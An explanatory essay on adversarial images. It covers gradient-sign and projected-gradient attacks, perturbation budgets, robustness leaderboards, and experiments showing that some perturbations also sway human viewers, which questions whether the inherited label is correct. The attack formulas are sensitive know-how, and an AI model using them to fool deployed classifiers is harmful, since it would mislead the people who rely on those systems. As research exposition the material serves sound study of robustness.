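# Who decides the correct label when adversarial images also fool people

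## What does it mean to say that a model got a perturbed image wrong?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the standard case, a researcher takes a photograph that a model classifies correctly and changes the pixels by amounts most people would not notice, and the model then gives an absurd answer. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the best-known picture, a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after one such change. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and the field has grown since. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning from 2021 to July 2024.

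Most work on adversarial images counts a model as wrong if its answer to the altered picture differs from the label of the original. This convention depends on the assumption that the altered picture still shows the same thing. That is uncontroversial for the panda, but researchers rarely check it image by image.

### From pixels to an answer, and back

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network passes this list through layers of neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.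 The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into class probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. The model's answer, f(x), is the class with the largest probability.

Training sets the model's weights. A loss function measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the correct label. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall for a small change in each weight. It then shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many images.

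An attacker does the same calculation with the weights fixed and the pixels free, and goes uphill instead of down. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest version, which keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value and moves every value by the same amount ε:

Δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, x the image and y its label. In their demonstration on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ε was the smallest change in pixel value that an 8-bit image can store.

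Such tiny steps are enough because their effects add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n. With 150,528 values and a step of 4/255 each, that is about 2,361 times the average weight, whereas moving a single value from 0 to 1 changes the score by only one weight. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the attack to work. On a simple classifier that is a weighted sum, trained to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

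Stronger attacks change the image in many small steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues recompute the gradient after each step and, if the image is now too far from the original, replace it with the nearest permitted image. This method, projected gradient descent, is still the standard attack.

### How far is too far

Defining "too far" requires a limit, called the perturbation budget, and a way of measuring distance. The most common measure is the largest change to any pixel value. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, each made of 3,072 numbers, the usual budget is 8/255. This lets an attacker change every number at once by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The main alternative is Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5 on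 the same pictures, an attacker can change one value by half its range or all of them by about 2.3 steps each.

The choice of measure matters because the budget has to exclude changes that turn the picture into something else. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, preferred the largest-change measure because it stops an attacker from drawing or erasing a pen stroke by concentrating the change on a few pixels. Among handwritten digits other than 1s, the closest pair of different digits by Euclidean length was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. A 4 with random noise added was still a 4, but it was farther from its clean version, at 4.8. The largest-change measure put the two distances in the right order, with the noisy 4 at 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits at 0.76.

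That distance measure works better for digits, but it is still a substitute for a person's judgement. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, treat all such measures as approximations of what a human-like observer could tell apart.

### Perturbations that carry over

An attacker can often fool a network without having its weights, because a perturbation computed on one network tends to fool others, including networks with a different design or different training images. Goodfellow describes a 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which images built to fool four networks reduced a fifth network's accuracy to between 0 and 6%.

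Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer, in which a perturbation made for one model also fools another, to the perturbation's direction. Any perturbation that points roughly along a model's gradient will cause errors if it is large enough, and models trained on the same task learn similar weights and so have similar gradients. When a deep network and a much simpler model both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

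*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a newer account. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and changing one disturbs others. Networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, and so share weaknesses. The experiments behind this account used synthetic settings with controlled overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in toy models changing the overlap changes robustness, and vice versa, but for a real image network its experiments could test only the effect of robustness on overlap. Overlap is therefore probably part of the reason that adversarial examples transfer between networks, but how large a part is unclear. Whatever its cause, transfer makes it reasonable to ask whether a perturbation could also carry over to a human viewer,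 whose gradient nobody can compute.

### The y in the formula

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the usual measure of failure, the robust error, in essentially this form:

robust error of f = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of [ f(x + Δ) ≠ y ] ]

The inner bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. A photograph x with label y therefore scores 1 if any change Δ within the budget makes the model's answer differ from y. E is the expected value over photographs and their labels, in practice the average over a test set. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this expected value.

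The label y belongs to x, but the model classifies x + Δ, a different image that nobody has labelled. The formula applies y to this second image too, which makes y an inherited label.

As Goodfellow explains, having people label every attacked image is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label from the nearest image that has one. The attack depends on the model, so each new model needs a new set of images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so attacking each one once for each of a hundred networks would produce a million images to label.

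To say what the shortcut assumes, Tramèr and colleagues introduce a labelling oracle, O. It is an imagined source of true labels for every possible image, altered or not, and it may also answer "no label", written ⊥, for an image that shows none of the classes. The inherited label is correct as long as

O(x + Δ) = O(x) = y for every Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε.

In words, no allowed change alters the oracle's answer. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, had already objected that most earlier definitions left out the oracle and assumed this. Their definition includes it as an explicit condition, as does the one in Petersen and Zech's textbook, where the true classifier is "interpreted as how a human would classify the data".

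Wang and colleagues also give an example where the oracle actually exists. To learn whether an altered PDF file is still malicious, one can open it on an isolated virtual machine and watch what it does. There is no such test for an altered photograph. What the camera was pointing at settles the label of the original, but not of the altered version, which isn't a record of anything.

The first argument for the assumption was about rounding. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than one brightness step, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond to changes below that size. This is a good argument and needs no human judge, but it does not cover budgets of four or eight steps. For a far larger budget on handwritten digits, a quarter of the full range, they pointed out that the images are nearly pure black and white and that people read the altered ones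 without difficulty, which already relies on human judgment. Goodfellow later advised making ε as large as possible while still preserving the class, to test the model on more of the space of images. This deliberately puts the budget close to the point where the assumption fails.

### The same label in training and in the scores

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, uses the inherited label too. Mądry and colleagues set it up as a contest between two optimisations:

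min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over allowed Δ of L(θ, x + Δ, y) ]

where L is the loss. At each training step the program first attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, always with y as the right answer. A network trained this way learns to keep its answer fixed throughout the budget, whatever the pictures there look like to people.

Most researchers measure robust accuracy with RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed the budgets and a standard set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, which runs each attack on the images that the earlier ones failed on. A stronger attack might succeed where all four fail, so the score is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. The budgets came from earlier work, which had chosen them so that "the true label should stay the same". They are now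 conventional, and the four main networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were still trained with a budget of 4/255.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the leaderboard's scores in July. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

| Images | Measure and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
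| CIFAR-10 | largest change, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | largest change, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | largest change, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network reaches 75.28% accuracy against attacks within the 8/255 budget and 93.6% on clean images. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported 46%, against a weaker attack. This is real progress, but the best network still fails on about a quarter of the images. We can't tell from the score how many of those failures are on images that people, too, would no longer give the old label.

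### From a cat to a dog in 64 steps

The assumption cannot hold for every image, which we can prove by blending a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog of the same size in 64 equal steps. Image 0 is the cat, image 1 is 63 parts cat to 1 part dog, image 2 is 62 parts to 2, and so on until image 64, which is the dog. A pixel value can differ between the two photographs by at most its full range, so it changes by at most 1/64 of that range from one image to the next, which is slightly less than the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255.

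The oracle's answer must change somewhere along the chain, because image 0 shows a cat and image 64 is the photograph of the dog. Every step is within the budget, so at least one change within the budget alters the oracle's answer, whether to "dog" or to "no label". At that step, the label inherited from the previous image is wrong. A smaller budget makes the chain longer, but the same argument applies.

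A defender of the benchmarks can fairly reply that test sets contain photographs rather than half-blended animals, and that a clear photograph of a cat may be far from anything people would call a dog. Tramèr and colleagues define this distance, ε*(x), as the size of the smallest change that makes O assign x to a different class. If the budget is smaller than ε*(x), no allowed change can turn x into another class, though some might still leave it unrecognisable. The blend itself does little to weaken this reply, because if the oracle's answer first became "dog" at image 40, the change would be up to 40/64 of the range, about forty times the budget.

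But the blend is only one route from cat to dog, and nothing suggests that it is the shortest. The shortest route is the one that matters, and finding it takes a search that tests its results on whoever plays the oracle. Attack algorithms search for short routes across the network's boundary, not across O's. Finding out whether the two boundaries ever lie close together would take experiments on each photograph.

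The middle of the chain poses a further difficulty, because Wang and colleagues stipulate a noise-free oracle that gives one answer per image. Real viewers of image 32 would disagree with each other, and the same viewer might answer differently after a longer look. The stipulation is harmless as long as everyone agrees about the images that matter. Experiments since 2018, however, have found that some perturbations computed to fool networks also shift the answers people give. If the same perturbation can shift both the model's answer and the answers of the people who stand in for the oracle, it is unclear who should decide where in the chain the correct label changes from cat to dog.

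## Do perturbations made for machines mislead people who see them briefly?

In 2018 most researchers assumed that perturbations that transfer between networks have no effect on people, though nobody had tested this thoroughly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people altered photographs for about a sixteenth of a second. The perturbations pushed people's answers towards the class the attack had aimed at. The effect was small, so the finding depends heavily on the controls, which had to show that the perturbation did more than make the image harder to recognise.

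### An attack without the viewer's gradient

Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer to reach the human viewer, and computed their perturbations on ten networks at once. The attack raised a combined probability for the target class:

P(y | x) ∝ exp( (1/10) · Σₖ log Pₖ(y | x) )

Here Pₖ(y | x) is the probability that network k assigns to class y for image x. The formula is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten probabilities, so the result stays low if even one network assigns the target class a probability near zero. The attack therefore has to raise that probability in all ten networks, which makes the perturbation less likely to depend on the quirks of a single network.

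The researchers placed a layer in front of each network to imitate the blur of the eye. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so the layer blurred parts of the image more the farther they were from the centre. The amount of blur was based on measurements of the macaque visual system and the distance between the viewer and the screen. Fine detail near the edge of the picture therefore had little effect on the networks' scores, so adding it there would have done little to help the attack.

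The attack changed each pixel value in steps of 2, up to a budget of ε = 32 on the 0–255 scale. That is eight times the standard ImageNet budget, and people could see the perturbation, but Elsayed and colleagues judged it small enough that a person with unlimited time would still give the original label. Where the original label was one of the possible answers, they kept only images that fooled all ten networks. The attacks also succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two other networks not used to make them.

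### A sixteenth of a second, then a mask

The participants were 38 people from the researchers' own institution. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The participant looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, then saw a photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten high-contrast random patterns followed, each lasting 20 milliseconds. The participant then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", within a little over two seconds. Each person did between 140 and 950 trials.

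Psychologists call the random patterns a mask. The visual system keeps processing an image after it leaves the screen, and a new pattern in the same place cuts this short. Elsayed and colleagues rushed people in this way for two reasons. First, people with plenty of time hardly ever mistake a cat for a dog, so a small influence on their answers would not show. Second, the brain sends signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, whereas the ten networks only pass signals forward. A brief, masked image leaves little time for that feedback, which should make human vision more like the networks'.

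The two buttons make this a forced choice, since the participant can't answer "neither" or "I don't know". Forced choice is a sensitive method because even a faint impression can influence a guess, and because the rate for pure guessing is known to be 50%. But because participants have to choose, an answer of "dog" doesn't show that they saw a dog.

### The flipped perturbation and the question with no right answer

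People might make more mistakes on perturbed photographs than on clean ones simply because any visible noise makes a picture harder to recognise. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues included a third kind of image, in which they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped perturbation has the same size and texture, but its parts no longer line up with the parts of the picture they were designed for. Flipping removes nearly all of the perturbation's effect on networks. The two test networks correctly classified between 85% and 95% of the images with flipped perturbations, compared with 6% to 17% of those with unflipped ones.

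If people also do worse on images with the unflipped perturbation than on those with the flipped one, the amount of noise cannot explain the difference. But a perturbation that lines up with the picture might cause mistakes by covering details that matter, such as the edge of an ear, while the flipped copy covers a patch of background. People would then make more mistakes even though the perturbation didn't make the image look more like the other class.

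The fourth condition, which the researchers called "false", tests whether the perturbation does more than hide parts of the image. The photograph shows neither of the two classes that participants can choose. In a cat-and-dog session, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40, and must still press "cat" or "dog". Hiding parts of the aeroplane gives no reason to prefer either wrong answer, so if the perturbation does only that, people should pick the targeted class half the time.

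People picked the target class significantly more often than chance in all three image groups. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for vegetables. It was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly, which fits the idea that the perturbation sometimes gave them a clear impression of the target.

This condition still has a weakness, because the images could have slightly resembled their targets before they were perturbed. The researchers kept only images that fooled at least seven of the ten networks, and a photograph of a fox, for example, may be easier to push towards "dog" than towards "cat". A later experiment avoided this problem by comparing two perturbations of the same photograph.

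### How much accuracy people lost

For the other three conditions, Elsayed and colleagues counted how many people were less accurate on the adversarial images than on each kind of control.

| Pair of classes | People tested | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than on flipped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

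The comparison with clean images gives a clear result for cats and dogs, but the important comparison is with flipped images, and its counts are less convincing. If the direction of the perturbation made no difference, each person would be equally likely to do worse on either kind of image. Chance would produce 22 or more out of 35 about 9% of the time, 16 or more out of 24 about 8% of the time, and 23 or more out of 32 about 1% of the time.

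These counts don't show how much worse each person did, but averages over all trials reflect that. For the pets and the vegetables, chance would produce the difference in averages less than once in a thousand times. For spiders and snakes the figure was 5%, on the border of what psychologists accept. It's odd that this pair gave the weakest result here and the strongest in the "false" condition, though it also had the fewest participants.

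Five years later, an overlapping team reanalysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). They compared people's average error rates across all three pairs and found a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points between adversarial and flipped images. So the effect is probably real, but the same perturbations that cut a test network's accuracy from about 90% to about 10% reduced time-limited observers' accuracy by less than 10 percentage points.

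In the reviews that NIPS published in 2018, one referee suspected that people chose the target class because cats and dogs look alike at a glance. That would explain mistakes in general, but not why people made more of them when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. Another referee worried that people sometimes pressed the wrong button, but those errors should be equally common in every condition. The first referee also objected that people do not normally see the world in flashes, and this is harder to answer.

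### The same cats and dogs without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people online and no time limit. People chose the wrong animal for 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the flipped ones. The team concluded that some of the original effect may come from the perturbation hiding details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Looking longer does not reveal those hidden details.

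The result also bears on the assumption that a perturbation of this size leaves the true label unchanged. People with unlimited time still gave the original label for more than 86% of the adversarial images, so the assumption holds for most of them. But the gap of 4.6 points is about as large as the low end of the range for brief viewing. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and screens, though extra time doesn't seem to make the effect disappear. Elsayed and colleagues had argued that their images fooled hurried viewers without changing the true class, an argument that depends on what people would say with more time.

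Hidden detail cannot favour one wrong answer over another, so this problem does not affect the "false" condition. That condition is therefore the better evidence that the perturbation conveys something of the target class to people.

### Pairs of nearly identical pictures

A budget of 32 is also far larger than those used in robustness tests. To find out whether smaller perturbations affect people, Veerabadran and colleagues changed the task. They showed participants two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Because both versions showed the same object, any consistent preference had to come from the perturbations, which had budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

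The team ran three versions of this experiment online, with 389, 396 and 389 people. Each person did 104 trials, including eight with an obvious answer to catch people who were not paying attention. The versions differ in which two images they pair, and each rules out an explanation that another leaves open.

Experiment 1 was the team's reanalysis of the 2018 data. In Experiment 2, both pictures came from the same photograph, for example of a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident that it was a cat and the other made them less confident. It makes sense to ask which of these pictures looks more cat-like, so confusion about the task can't explain a preference. Haste can't explain it either, because people could look for as long as they liked. But the first perturbation might sharpen the cat and the second blur it.

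Experiment 3 compared two versions of a photograph of something other than a cat. One had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. Both versions therefore had the same amount and kind of perturbation, so its general texture or strength cannot explain people's choices. However, a perturbation may be more visible when it lines up with the picture. A separate test found that people did see the unflipped versions as more distorted, but that this distortion did not account for their choices.

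In Experiment 4, one version of an omelette picture might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People saw the same pairs in different blocks of trials, choosing the more cat-like picture in some blocks and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always picked the sharper or less distorted picture would make the same choice under both questions, so they would match the attack on one question, miss on the other, and average 50%. A rate above 50% requires that the choice change with the question. The drawback is that the question is strange, since neither omelette looks like a cat, and different people may understand it differently.

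People preferred the targeted picture in all three experiments. Averaged over the four budgets, they chose it 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in Experiment 2 and 5 to 7 points more in Experiments 3 and 4. The preference grew with the budget and appeared for every target class. The remaining explanations differ between experiments, so no single one accounts for all three results. Experiment 4 used two perturbations of the same photograph, so the effect cannot come from a photograph's prior resemblance to the target.

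### What a preference of 52% means

At the smallest perturbation budget, 2 out of 255, people in Experiment 4 chose the targeted picture on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If we assume viewers detect the direction of the perturbation on some trials and guess on the rest, these figures correspond to detection on 4% of trials for people and about 71% for the network.

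No participant could notice an effect this small in their own answers. If the 96 ordinary trials were divided evenly among the four budgets, each person saw 24 pairs at the smallest budget, and a rate of 52% means about 12.5 targeted choices instead of 12. It took nearly 400 people to establish the difference. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary. They could still see clearly what the photograph showed.

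Someone can therefore find one omelette very slightly more cat-like than another and still call both omelettes, and the labelling oracle O from the previous section would return "omelette" for both. Veerabadran and colleagues checked this by asking people to classify single perturbed images, and the participants made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16. These experiments therefore give no reason to doubt the inherited label for budgets up to 16. They show that the perturbation carries some information about the target class that people can use when nothing else distinguishes the two pictures.

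It is only partly clear what that information consists of. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations tended to break up the edges of objects, strengthen other edges and alter textures. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. People reliably found the self-attention perturbations more like the target. Those perturbations also contained more edges, though edge strength predicted people's choices only weakly, with a correlation of 0.16. Adding the blur layer to imitate the eye did not reliably increase the effect, so that step was not essential. The choice of network to attack seems to matter more, and later work has pursued this by attacking robust networks.

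### Guessing what the machine saw

In all these photographs, the viewer's answer may reflect either the original object or the perturbation. Fooling images contain no original object. They are patterns made from scratch that a network confidently classifies as some familiar object. Their creators had described some of them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people online that a machine had named each image and asked them to guess its answer from two labels. One was the network's label, and the other was a label from a different image in the set, chosen at random. Over 48 images, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. The rate was above 50% for 98% of the people and 94% of the images. A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), counted only the people and images whose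 rates were statistically distinguishable from 50%, which lowered these shares to 81.2% of the people and 85.4% of the images.

A random label is easy to reject. If the picture is an orange-yellow blob and the labels are "bagel" and "pinwheel", people can choose "bagel" by colour alone. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with the network's own second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". They also offered all 48 labels at once, and ran the same test asking only "What is this?", without mentioning a machine. Further experiments covered other kinds of adversarial image.

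In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated the average agreement between people and networks in each of these experiments.

| Images | Task | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 74.18% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 61.59% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.12% | 2.08% |
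| Fooling images | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 9.96% | 2.08% |
| Patterns like television static | Match a label to one of 8 images | 28.97% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits, excluding the original | 16% | 11.11% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | Network's label or a random one | 73.49% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | Network's label or a random one | 59.55% | 50% |

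Agreement is above chance in every row but modest in most. People did only slightly better than guessing on the digits, which are among the closest to an ordinary perturbed image because each still shows its original digit. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the famous panda image.

For most of their experiments, Zhou and Firestone had instead reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance. With 48 labels, this share was about 90%. Dujmović and colleagues pointed out that a person needed only two matches in 48 to count towards that figure, and that about 45% of participants would have counted even if blindfolded. None of the 335 people who did the 48-label tasks agreed with the network on as many as half of the images. Firestone, who reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' paper for *eLife*, replied in the published review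 with a comparison to dieting. One can ask how much weight people lost on average, or how many of them lost any. He argued that both questions are sensible, and that answering the second is enough to refute a claim that the diet does nothing.

### Harder alternatives, other images

In their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the 48 fooling images and offered people alternative labels that shared some visible feature with the picture. For example, one image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". The alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also have a glowing curve. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Another group, given random alternatives for the same images, chose it 49.8% of the time.

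Firestone objected that the researchers had picked these alternatives by eye, so it was no surprise that other people found them plausible too. The objection is fair if the question is whether the images mean anything at all to people, but weaker if it is whether people classify them as the network does. The network assigned more than 99% confidence to "volcano" out of all 1,000 ImageNet labels, which included lighters and missiles. People could tell that the image belonged with glowing, curved things, but not which one it was.

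The choice of images mattered just as much. There were five fooling images for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which looked most and least like the label. A new group agreed with the network well above chance on the best images and below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. The team also made new static-like images with a standard gradient attack. For these, agreement was exactly what guessing would produce, and no single image did better. Firestone accepted this last result but suggested that human eyes might be too coarse to pick up the relevant detail, citing the simulated retina of Elsayed and colleagues. The later finding that the retina layer made no reliable difference weakens that suggestion.

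Zhou and Firestone had also conjectured that if noise is visible and fools many systems, people will tend to find that the image resembles its target. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but less often than chance when they were well chosen. So the conjecture holds only for a weak sense of "resembles". With the well-chosen alternatives, two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, whereas a network and a person did so about 10% of the time. People agreed with each other more than they agreed with the networks.

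The evidence supports Zhou and Firestone's more modest claim, that these images are not meaningless to people and that people can often tell a machine's label from an arbitrary one. Dujmović and colleagues accept that agreement is often above chance, but attribute it to superficial features such as colour, together with the short list of answers. The evidence does not support the stronger reading that people and networks recognise the same objects in the images. Even in the original 48-label data, people's most popular answer differed from the network's for at least three quarters of the images.

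Zhou and Firestone distinguished between what an image looks like and what it appears to be. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People keep these two judgements apart, but a classifier has only one kind of output, and a forced choice also limits participants to one. The correct label of a photograph depends on what it appears to be, but most of the experiments in this section measured what it looks like, given a short list of options. The brief-viewing experiment comes closer to measuring what it appears to be, because people had to name the object in front of them, though they too had only two buttons.

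The forced-choice tasks didn't let people answer "no label", which the oracle can also return. A person who saw only a furry smear had to call it a cat or a dog. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a protocol that adds a "cannot tell" button and includes images with random noise of the same Euclidean size as the perturbation. If the perturbation only degrades the picture, people should press the button about as often as they do for random noise. If it makes the picture look like the target class, they should name that class more often.

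## Can a small change alter what people see under ordinary viewing?

In the experiments so far, an omelette perturbed towards "cat" still looked like an omelette. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced a much stronger effect in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Most people who saw their altered photographs no longer named the original category, even without a mask or time pressure. The main difference is that the earlier studies computed their perturbations on standard networks, while Gaziv and colleagues also used robust ones.

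### Nine buttons and no mask

The participants were 119 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, about as long as the eye rests on one spot in ordinary viewing. A blank grey screen followed for another 200 milliseconds, and then nine buttons appeared: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. People could take as long as they liked to choose.

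The researchers computed the perturbations on four versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. One was standard, and the other three were trained to resist perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1, 3 or 10. The researchers used projected gradient descent either to lower the network's score for the correct category (an untargeted perturbation) or to raise its score for one of the other eight (a targeted perturbation).

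People working online sometimes press a button without looking, so each session included ten trials with a blue circle or triangle that no attentive person could get wrong. The team used errors on these trials to correct each person's results. The average rate of random pressing was only 4.9%, so the correction made little difference.

Random noise served as another control. According to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people misclassified 11.6% of clean photographs and 13.4% of photographs with random noise of length 30, so any large effect at that length must come from the perturbation's pattern.

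### What people reported

Perturbations from the standard network barely changed people's answers, even at a length of 30. With untargeted perturbations of the same length from the robust network trained at 3, people no longer named the original category about 90% of the time.

That figure is less informative than it looks. If the photographs had become unrecognisable and people had pressed buttons at random, eight in nine answers (89%) would also have missed the original category. The untargeted result shows that people no longer recognised the original object, but not that they saw a different one.

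Targeted perturbations can change what people see. At a perturbation length of 30, people chose the attack's target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. If we assume that people either saw the target or guessed evenly among the nine buttons, they saw it on about 55% of trials. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target category, up to the same length, had no such effect.

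The result also held for other starting pictures. People named the target for 51% of images from a different collection of the same animals, 55% of everyday pictures from phones and social media, and 70% of pure noise images. For some targets, though, the noise often didn't become a convincing picture.

Nobody can compute an attack directly on a person, so the fair comparison is with a network that also wasn't used to compute the attack. Gaziv and colleagues trained a second robust network in the same way from a different random start. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong for people to lose the original category as often as this network did. The gap was far larger for standard networks, where perturbations that reliably fooled a second network had almost no effect on people.

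Haste does not explain the results, because when the team varied the viewing time, people failed to choose the original category about as often at 800 milliseconds as at 100. But this test used only untargeted perturbations with a length of 20. Even 800 milliseconds allows only a few eye movements, and the picture disappeared before people chose a button. We don't know what they would have chosen if they had looked at the picture for a minute.

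### How small is a length of 30?

The pictures are of the usual size, with 150,528 values between 0 and 1. The longest possible change, from all black to all white, is the square root of 150,528, or about 388. Dividing a perturbation's length by 388 gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per value:

30 / 388 ≈ 0.077, or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps.

The same calculation puts the other budgets on one scale.

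| Change to the picture | Limit | Root-mean-square change per value, in steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the most effective robust network | Euclidean length 3 | at most 2 |
| ImageNet leaderboard | largest change 4/255 | at most 4 |
| CIFAR-10 leaderboard | largest change 8/255 | at most 8 |
| Nine-button experiment | Euclidean length 30 | at most 20 |
| Brief, masked viewing in 2018 | largest change 32/255 | at most 32 |
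| Replacing one ImageNet photograph with another | length typically about 130 | about 85 |

The perturbations were small compared with the difference between two photographs, but large by the standards of robustness tests. The ImageNet leaderboard's budget limits a perturbation's length to about 6.1. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that perturbations from even their most effective network had to reach a length of about 9 before people chose the target more than 10% of the time. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that perturbations within the usual budget change which category people see.

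The average also doesn't show where in the picture the changes are. An attack limited to a tenth of the picture could move every value there by about 62 steps, which is enough to draw an eye or erase an ear.

The cat-to-dog blend described earlier doesn't show how small a change can move an image from one category to another. A blend of length 30 covers less than a quarter of the distance to a typical second photograph, and people still name the first animal. The attack on a robust network often reaches another category with a change of length 30 or less.

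### Why robust networks lead to changes that people see

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe how changing an image to raise a standard network's score for some class generally yields a grainy version of the original. The same procedure on a robust network yields an image that resembles the class. They also found this effect in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of the image, so adversarial training is not the only way to produce it.

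Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric account of the grainy pictures in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They considered the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and estimated how many independent directions that set extends in. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. By the same measure, real photographs of a class vary in only about 10.

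A simplified model shows why this matters. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when the difference is squared, so two random images with D values are at a squared distance of about D/6. If a class region extends freely in d directions, one can match those d coordinates exactly, and only the other D − d contribute:

squared distance to the region ≈ (D − d)/6

For a region with few directions, this distance is about 500 on CIFAR-10 images. As d approaches D, it shrinks towards zero, or to about 50 in Salvatore and colleagues' full model, which also accounts for the region's limited size. A standard network's "cat" region therefore passes close to every photograph, and the nearest point in it is almost never a picture of a cat. An attack changes the photograph just enough to reach that region, and people see the change as a little grain.

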